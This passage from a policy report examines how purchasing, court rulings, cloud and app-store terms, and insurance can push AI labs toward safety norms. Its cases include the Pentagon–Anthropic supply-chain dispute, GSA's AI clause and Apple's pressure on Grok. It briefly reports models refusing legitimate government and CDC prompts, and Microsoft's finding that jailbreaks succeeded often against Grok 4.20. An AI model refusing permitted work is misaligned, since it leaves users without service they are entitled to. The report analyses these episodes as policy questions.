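The government has used purchasing much more aggressively against a lab that kept a restriction on the use of its model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

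In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its remaining restrictions with "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's rivals.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier that might compromise its systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

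Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that needed to phase them out had up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

#### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a software supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation already under way.

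According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic was risking its relationship with the military over uses that nobody intended.

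The strongest part of this case is that commanders need to know in advance whether a tool will work, and a vendor's restrictions can be hard to interpret in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026) made this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepted that companies may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

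#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "all lawful uses" could permit surveillance that legislators had never considered. Amodei said the company was not second-guessing military operations, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

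Anthropic also said that it had no technical means of doing what Michael feared, because once it had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract.

That addresses the worry about remote sabotage, but not the worry that a model's training might lead it to refuse a task. The Pentagon had a partial remedy for refusals, because it and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

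#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense statute covering national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had "ample support" for saying so |
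| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the order to contractors and the government-wide ban | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

Lin relied heavily on what the officials had written. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Lin thought this made little sense if Michael believed the company might sabotage the military.

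The Pentagon had also skipped procedural steps, and Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models failing during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

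Lin had considered a similar episode, in which Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company worked promptly to fix the problem, and Lin saw nothing to suggest that it had acted maliciously or even negligently. Such a refusal is a nuisance for the customer, but it looks more like a configuration problem than a threat to national security.

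The dispute was still open in late 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

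#### Lessons for purchasers

The effect of a purchasing rule depends heavily on how far it reaches. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other businesses would leave. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the measures. The threat to Anthropic's other customers gave the government most of its power, but the order barring contractors from all dealings with the company also most clearly exceeded Hegseth's authority.

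An agency that wants to use purchasing against a holdout can avoid most of these problems. It should adopt the rule before any dispute starts, apply it to every bidder, and limit it to products the government is paying for. It should also give the company notice and a chance to respond, and keep the company's public statements out of the decision. Officials who announce a penalty on social media before writing down the reasons make the company's lawsuit much easier.

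Those precautions protect fair procedure, but they would not stop an administration from adopting a bad rule. A contract term that requires every supplier to allow "any lawful use" is uniform and known in advance, but it rewards the labs with the fewest restrictions. Supporters of using government purchasing to promote safety have to consider that the next officials may use it to weaken safety norms.

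### GSA's new contract clause

A new GSA clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, already gives agencies several of the powers in the sample wording. It began in March 2026 as a draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA published a second draft in June and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

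*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA has issued the draft clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, which presumably includes xAI's. GSA still plans a formal rule with another round of public comment.

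The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. Within seven days, contractors must report any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers more biased or less truthful. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

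The seven-day rule improves safety because nothing in the Accord's four layers requires a company to tell its customers when safeguards get weaker. The testing power is broad enough to cover dangerous abilities. But the clause mainly protects government data, and it does not make a safety framework or a system card a condition of sale. An agency that wanted to require either would have to add its own eligibility rule.

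The government may also suspend a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor satisfactorily addressed performance problems. The new wording lets an agency act quickly in an emergency, but it gives the contractor no clear way to get the suspension lifted, and an official could use it against a company for unrelated reasons.

Some critics of the clause worried about political misuse. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from the executive order on neutrality, and told contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thought the final text had "less opportunity for political weaponization" but still left officials some room to compel a vendor to act. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation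 asked what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

The treatment of subcontractors is the biggest gap for anyone concerned with holdouts. The June draft covered the entire supply chain, including developers with no direct government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final version covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this change over the summer, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

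That principle makes sense for privacy, since a company that never sees the data cannot leak it, but it works badly for model safety because many of the risks come from how the developer trained and tested the model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts when its models ran on other companies' systems, and another developer could be in the same position. The main contractor must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but a developer that falls outside the definition has no direct duties under the clause.

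### A precedent from synthetic DNA

The government has tried before to use its money to reward suppliers that follow a voluntary safety norm, in the market for custom DNA. Scientists can order this DNA by mail from specialist companies. Careful suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks take time and money, and no US law requires them, so a supplier that skips them can sell DNA faster and more cheaply.

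In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the norm with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were legal to sell and harmless on their own, but someone with the right skills could have joined them together, and good screening should catch that kind of evasion.

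The White House's science office published a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders in April 2024. From spring 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed it. Because federal grants pay for so much American biology, the rule would have affected far more sales than the government's own orders. A supplier that refused to screen could have stayed in business, but it would have lost many of its best customers.

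The framework did not last long enough to show whether this would work. In May 2025, days after the purchasing requirement was due to start, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a replacement. Suppliers that had spent money on better screening could no longer count on gaining customers from the rule.

An AI version could require universities and contractors to spend federal money only on models whose developers publish safety frameworks and test results. It would reach many buyers who never deal with GSA. The 1918 influenza test suggests that a supplier's own declaration is not enough, and that somebody should occasionally try to get past the safeguards. A rule enacted by Congress would be much harder to withdraw than one that depended on the White House.

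### State purchasing rules

States can keep setting their own terms for buying AI when federal policy changes. A 2023 Connecticut law requires the state to have policies on how its agencies buy and use AI. The same year, an order from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, led to purchasing guidelines for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar material. Under the guidelines, published in 2024, bidders must disclose generative AI in their products, and state officials assess its risks before buying.

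Newsom went further in March 2026, a month after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. He told state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Grok's sexualized images would fall under illegal content. He also told the state to review federal supply-chain-risk designations itself, so that a company would not automatically lose California's business over an improper one.

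These subjects overlap only partly with the voluntary safety norms. A vendor could have excellent safeguards against discrimination and still have no plan for a model that helps design a pathogen. California could also ask large developers for proof that they follow the frameworks they publish under SB 53, and refuse to renew the contracts of those that don't.

Cities and smaller states have less bargaining power, but they can all use the same paperwork. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives local governments a template contract and a standard fact sheet for AI vendors to complete. A lab can easily ignore one city's questionnaire, but it would find it harder to ignore hundreds of customers asking for the same evidence. It could also answer them all with one document.

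State purchasing also has some protection from the federal campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft legislation that would override many of those laws but exempt states' own purchasing and use of AI.

That protection has limits. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The court rejected the state's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, and held that the rule punished conduct that federal law already governed. No comparable federal law covers AI safety, so the case is not a close match. Still, a state could more easily defend a requirement for evidence about the model it was buying than a boycott of SpaceX until it changed how it ran its whole AI business.

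## Using the terms of cloud providers, chip suppliers and app stores

A private supplier can turn a customer away without showing that the customer has broken any law. AI labs need such suppliers for the computing power they buy or rent to train models, the cloud platforms where they sell those models to businesses, and the app stores through which they reach people's phones.

Pressure at the training stage could stop a lab from building a dangerous model. Once the model exists, a cloud platform or app store can only insist on safeguards or make the model harder to sell. But there is much better evidence about these later stages, because Microsoft and Apple have both had to decide what to do about Grok.

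### How quickly a supplier can act

A cloud contract normally includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. It may also let the provider check who its customers are, audit their records, suspend their accounts after notice, or end the contract.

Amazon used several of these powers in January 2021 against Parler, a social network popular with conservatives that preferred to remove as few posts as possible. Parler had run on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), since 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the dispute. AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts encouraging violence. After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, Parler had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it acknowledged might encourage violence. On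 January 9, AWS announced that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight the next day, and Parler then went offline.

Parler sued on January 11 and asked the court to restore its service while the case continued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. But the next provision let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the account, and any breach gave AWS that right. Parler had not denied that some posts broke the rules, so Judge Barbara Rothstein thought its contract claim was likely to fail.

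Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, which Parler said had similar posts. Rothstein found no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. She refused the request on January 21. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favored making AWS host such violent content.

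The ruling was preliminary, and Parler could still pursue its lawsuit. But the ruling suggests that a supplier with broad contract terms can act within two days and keep the customer offline during the early stages of a legal fight. Parler told the court that the suspension threatened it with "extinction". By the time of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*).

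### Rules about use and rules about testing

The AWS policy in the Parler case prohibited illegal, harmful or offensive uses, including activities that "may be harmful to others". According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, all customers must follow an acceptable-use policy and a code of conduct for AI services. These prohibit uses such as the mass surveillance of civilians, and go further than the AWS policy by also requiring practices such as human oversight and access controls.

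None of the requirements described in the court's order or Microsoft's summary would make a lab publish a safety framework. A lab could restrict access to its systems and have people supervise them, yet still release a model without testing whether it helps with biological weapons. A provider might argue that skipping the test was "harmful to others", since the AWS wording is broad enough to allow that reading. But a lab cannot plan for a duty it learns about only when its provider threatens to suspend its service.

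A provider that wanted to enforce the voluntary norms would need a specific clause. It could read:

1. "This clause applies to any customer using the service to train a general-purpose model whose total training, here and elsewhere, exceeds 10²⁶ computing operations."
2. "Before training starts, the customer must publish a safety framework that includes the conditions under which it will not release a model. It must publish a system card by the day of release."
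3. "The customer must give its results on biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks to an independent evaluator acceptable to both parties. The evaluator will tell the provider only whether the customer has complied."
4. "If the customer has not complied, the provider will give written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. It may then refuse new computing capacity and, after another 60 days, suspend training. It may suspend service immediately only to prevent serious and imminent harm."
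5. "The provider will apply the same requirements to models that it trains itself."

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from California's SB 53. The clause would count all of a model's training, so a lab could not escape it by dividing the work among several providers. The 30-day period would be more useful than the one in Parler's contract because the provider could skip it only in an emergency.

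SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The clause would mainly add release conditions and an outside check. A lab could still write very lenient release conditions, so the provider would have to decide whether to set a minimum standard. Setting one would require more technical judgment than checking that a document exists.

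Chip suppliers have less control after delivery, because the buyer usually owns the chips. A chipmaker could put similar terms in its sales contracts, but it would have to enforce them mainly by withholding future shipments or technical support. Nvidia has signed the White House Accord, so it could reasonably ask its largest customers to show that they have the controls it promised to adopt itself. But a competing chipmaker might not impose that condition on them.

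### Microsoft's handling of Grok

Microsoft tests some of the models it sells and can delay or restrict them. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X while Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 on its Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's testers spent the month trying to make the model misbehave. One source called some of the first results "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft usually offered new OpenAI models as soon as they came out, but it was preparing only a private preview of Grok 4.

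Microsoft made Grok 4 available on Azure after about a month of joint safety work with xAI. It emphasized in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that its content filter was on by default. According to *Default safety policies*, Microsoft applies default protections to every model in its catalog except audio models, so this was not much of a special precaution.

Microsoft was more candid about a later model, Grok 4.20. In the product listing, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, Microsoft warns that it found the model "less safe" than others it had tested and sold directly through Azure. Grok was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content or to glorify self-harm. Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, were also much more successful.

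Microsoft requires customers to give Grok 4.20 written safety instructions and use the Azure content filter. It also tells them that these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and that they should test the model themselves before putting it into a product. It still lists the model as generally available.

This warning is valuable because it comes from a company that earns money by selling the model. A bank choosing between two models can act on it without understanding xAI's safety framework. The required filter may also prevent some harm, though only for customers who get Grok through Azure.

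Microsoft's approach probably put little pressure on xAI. The delay to Grok 4 gave xAI a reason to cooperate on safety, but Microsoft later sold another xAI model that it considered less safe than the alternatives. Most of the extra work fell on customers. The specific harms Microsoft listed were ones that could quickly embarrass a business. A high jailbreak rate matters for bioweapons risk because an attacker would try to get around the safeguards, but it does not show how much useful help the model could then give.

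Microsoft's testing is also uneven. According to its *Safety evaluations transparency note*, Microsoft has not evaluated models it classes as "Non-Microsoft Products", including Anthropic's. Grok therefore carries a warning partly because Microsoft sells it directly. To reward careful labs, a platform would have to test all the leading models in the same way, so that a model avoided a warning only by doing well in the tests.

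### Apple's threat to remove Grok

App stores have already credibly threatened xAI with removal. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. On January 9, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. They asked for a written answer by January 23, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*.

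The senators pointed out that both stores' rules already prohibited such images. They also made a shrewder argument in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. Apple and Google defend their control over apps, including in court, by claiming that it keeps users safer than downloading apps directly, and ignoring Grok would make that defense look much weaker. This gave the stores a commercial reason to enforce their rules, which gatekeepers often lack. In a January 14 letter, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), advocacy groups also asked Google to ban both apps.

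Apple made no public comment at the time, but it had privately found that both apps violated its rules. It described its actions in a letter to the senators dated January 30, which NBC News obtained in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple asked for a plan to moderate content and rejected xAI's first update as inadequate. Apple then decided that X had mostly fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok unless xAI made further changes. It approved a later version after more discussions.

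Over the same period, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of real people's photos, and blocked image generation in some countries. Sexualized deepfakes from Grok on X appeared to fall significantly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). But NBC News found that users could still get similar images by changing their prompts. X replied that it strictly prohibited such images and had extensive safeguards.

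It is hard to know how much of the improvement Apple caused. MacRumors called the company the instigator of the changes, but the main evidence is Apple's own letter to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) credits foreign governments instead, noting that fuller restrictions came only after investigations in the European Union and the United Kingdom and temporary bans in two Asian countries. Branch wrote it two months before Apple's letter became public, so he could not take the letter into account. Pressure from Apple and from governments probably both helped. Apple's was unusually specific because it examined each version of the app and could reject it.

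The store publicly reported to have demanded changes is Apple's. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy also covers apps that produce images. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports, however, that both stores still carried Grok in December 2026. Sherman, campaign director at UltraViolet, cites a Tech Transparency Project investigation that put the two companies' combined revenue from "nudify" apps at $3.9 billion. She counts Grok as one of these apps, and if the total includes it, some of that revenue may come from subscriptions that people bought for other reasons.

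Apple tightened its App Store rules on October 16, 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Apps must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, explicitly including AI-generated ones, or Apple can expel them. Developers who hide features that make such images until after Apple's review can also lose their developer accounts, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Sherman objects that Apple already prohibited these apps. Clearer wording may make the rules easier to enforce, but Apple could have removed Grok under the old ones.

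The episode fits the test for whether a lever constrains a lab. Losing iPhone users would have hurt xAI's consumer business, and it gave up little by restricting images that most customers did not want. A similar threat from Apple would be less effective at delaying an important new model, because xAI would lose more by waiting and could still offer the model on its website.

App stores could apply the same process to safety norms. Before approving an update that adds a new model, Apple could require a link to the model's system card. Its reviewers could check that the link worked and the card described the right model, which would have caught the missing card for Grok 4. The reviewers would be less able to judge a test for bioweapons risk.

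### When the customer can go elsewhere

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit shows that a supplier can withdraw part of a service, but that doing so may achieve little. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft began a review, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

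Smith said Microsoft protects customers' privacy and so had not looked at the customer's data. Its investigators used billing records, internal documents and messages instead. He thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticized the finished review for never examining the contents of the military data.

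A provider investigating an AI lab would have the same difficulty. Its billing records could show that a customer had used enough computing power to train a frontier model, but not whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The sample clause therefore requires the lab to produce evidence, so the provider does not have to search for it.

The unit seems to have protected itself before Microsoft acted. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft's wider business with the Israeli military continued. The digital rights group EFF had raised similar concerns with Google and Amazon, but neither gave a substantive response.

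The withdrawal still had some effect on Microsoft's rules. In June 2026 the company promised stronger reviews before it signs national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Checking a customer in advance makes sense when the customer can move its data before the supplier can finish investigating.

An AI lab may find it harder to switch providers, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of connected chips, and while these are scarce a rival provider may have none to spare. But a rival with spare chips would have a strong reason to offer them without the safety clause. If several providers agreed to refuse the same lab, they could violate antitrust law.

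The lever is also weak when a supplier has invested in the lab. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Suspending the lab would reduce such a supplier's sales and the value of its investment. The supplier would also know more about the lab than an ordinary supplier, so it might do better to ask for changes privately.

Cloud providers can do little through their terms to constrain training at SpaceX, which owns its main data centers. SpaceX rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and could put its own conditions on the labs that rent from it. App stores and hosting platforms still have some influence over Grok, but they can't stop SpaceX from training the next version.

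Hosting platforms have less leverage over a model once its weights are published. A platform that stops hosting the model inconveniences its own customers, but other people can still run copies elsewhere. xAI, for example, has published the weights of some older Grok models. A supplier could still refuse to help train a lab's next model, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

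### Should cloud providers have to check their customers?

A legal duty to check customers would stop careful cloud providers from losing business to careless ones. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. In 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks for companies that sell computing power. Providers would keep records on customers using enough computing power to train frontier models and report high-risk cases to the government.

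In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. It would not have covered a domestic lab. Identity checks alone would also add little in xAI's case, since providers already know who it is. To help enforce safety norms, a provider would also have to check what the customer had published and tested.

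The most serious objection to using these terms against a lab is that it would give a few large companies more power over speech. Rothstein noted that Parler had no First Amendment claim against AWS, because the amendment restricts only governments. A lab that lost its service over a controversial chatbot might not have one either.

Governments can also use suppliers to suppress speech that they could not easily ban themselves. Jamie Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, complained to Google about its removal of at least four apps for reporting immigration enforcement. Google had approved the apps, and all had been in its store for at least two months. Raskin said the company gave in after Trump administration officials complained. The three senators had cited the removal of such apps as evidence that Apple and Google could act quickly against Grok, but the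 removals also show the risk of encouraging stores to act under political pressure.

Supporters of checks can answer part of this concern by limiting the checks to testing and disclosure. A rule can require test results on bioweapons risk without covering a chatbot's political opinions. Suppliers could also publish the reasons for their decisions and let labs appeal to someone outside the company. These protections would make abuse easier to spot, but an administration that wanted to punish a lab could still press a supplier to find a technical breach.

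Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so they could use safety checks to obstruct rivals. Applying the same rules to their own models would reduce this risk, as would letting an independent evaluator decide whether a model passes. The providers would still control prices and access to scarce chips, so regulators would need to watch for safety terms that they enforced only against competitors.

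Customers also have good reason to keep their training data and model weights away from a cloud provider that competes with them. The evaluator could examine test results and tell the provider only whether the lab had passed. This would protect commercial secrets better than letting the provider inspect a customer's files. But the evaluator would need more than a finished report, since a lab could leave out its worst results.

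## Using insurance

An insurer pays part of the bill when a customer causes harm, so it can save money by insisting on safety, whereas a cloud provider loses revenue when it suspends a customer over safety. Insurers therefore have a good reason to care how an AI lab tests its models. In late 2026, however, many were protecting themselves more simply, by excluding AI from their policies.

### From inspection to refusal

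An insurer can influence a customer at five points. The middle column shows what each might look like for an AI lab.

| Step | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before cover | An outside evaluator tests the lab's model and safeguards | Access to the model and people who can judge it |
| Price | The lab pays less if its safeguards hold up | Loss data linking safeguards to claims |
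| Conditions | Cover continues only if the lab tests every major release | An agreed standard that a court could apply |
| Exclusions | The policy omits claims over a model released without a system card | Wording narrow enough for the lab to avoid |
| Refusal | The insurer turns away a lab with no safety framework | A buyer who must have cover and cannot get it elsewhere |

Premium discounts are a weak incentive when safeguards are expensive. Suppose a lab buys $50 million of cover, and better testing would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 4% to 2%. The insurer's expected claims would fall by $1 million a year, so it couldn't offer a discount much larger than that. If the testing costs $3 million a year, the lab saves money by skipping it and paying the higher premium.

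A condition can do more, because the insurer may refuse the whole $50 million claim if the lab breaks it. But if the insurer checks only after a claim arrives, the harm has already happened. A narrow exclusion works much like a condition because the lab can restore its cover by changing its conduct, which it can't do under a blanket exclusion for anything involving AI.

Refusing to insure a company works best when other businesses require it to have insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

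### Fire codes and cyber policies

Fire safety is the best example of insurers acting as private regulators. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but governments almost always do. Insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces its codes and setting premiums to match. Car insurers also funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

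*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at gathering and using information about risk. An insurer that imposes a useless rule also has to pay for the accidents the rule fails to prevent.

In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) expects insurers' withdrawal from covering AI risks to push companies toward clearer safety standards, because companies will want their cover back. She cites cyber insurance as a precedent. Insurers struggled to assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s, and she credits their worries with making multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a normal precaution.

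Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, took the opposite view in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argued that insurers are good at spreading losses but do much less to prevent them. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and competitors may copy what an insurer learns. An insurer can also profit from a dangerous activity indefinitely, as long as premiums cover the claims.

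The record of cyber insurance mostly supports the skeptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it in 2025 for lessons about AI. According to CSIS's summary, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

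CSIS accepts this account, but also says in the same report that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both claims could be partly right, since insurers may have spread one cheap, easily checked precaution without making their customers secure overall. If AI follows the same pattern, insurers will have the same trouble as app stores, which can check for a system card more easily than judge a bioweapons test.

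Fire was an easier problem because fires are common enough to produce plenty of data, an inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, and mortgage lenders usually require insurance.

### Insurers write AI out of their policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which most businesses carry. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the insurance agents' association Big I. A narrower version, the office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third, for product liability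 policies, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, most of them based on these forms. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Some insurers wrote harsher terms of their own. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI.

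AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. She has a commercial interest in that gap, but the number of filings is consistent with her claim.

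CSIS also reproduces an analysis of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight types of business insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count exaggerates how far insurers have retreated from AI risk, because it includes combinations that no one would expect to be covered, such as a patent claim under an employment policy.

The main problem with using the standard exclusions to influence a holdout is that they treat all models alike. They define generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. A hospital that chooses a carefully tested model loses the same cover as one that chooses a careless lab's model, so the exclusions give hospitals no reason to prefer the careful lab.

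### Policies that come with a test

In a small specialist market, insurers distinguish between AI systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover for problems such as invented facts and regulatory violations. Before agreeing to cover a customer, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how the customer governs AI.

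The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closest to the fire-code model. It offers up to $50 million in coverage to companies whose AI agents pass AIUC-1, an auditable standard for safety and reliability. Outside evaluators repeat the checks every quarter, which suits products that change often. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

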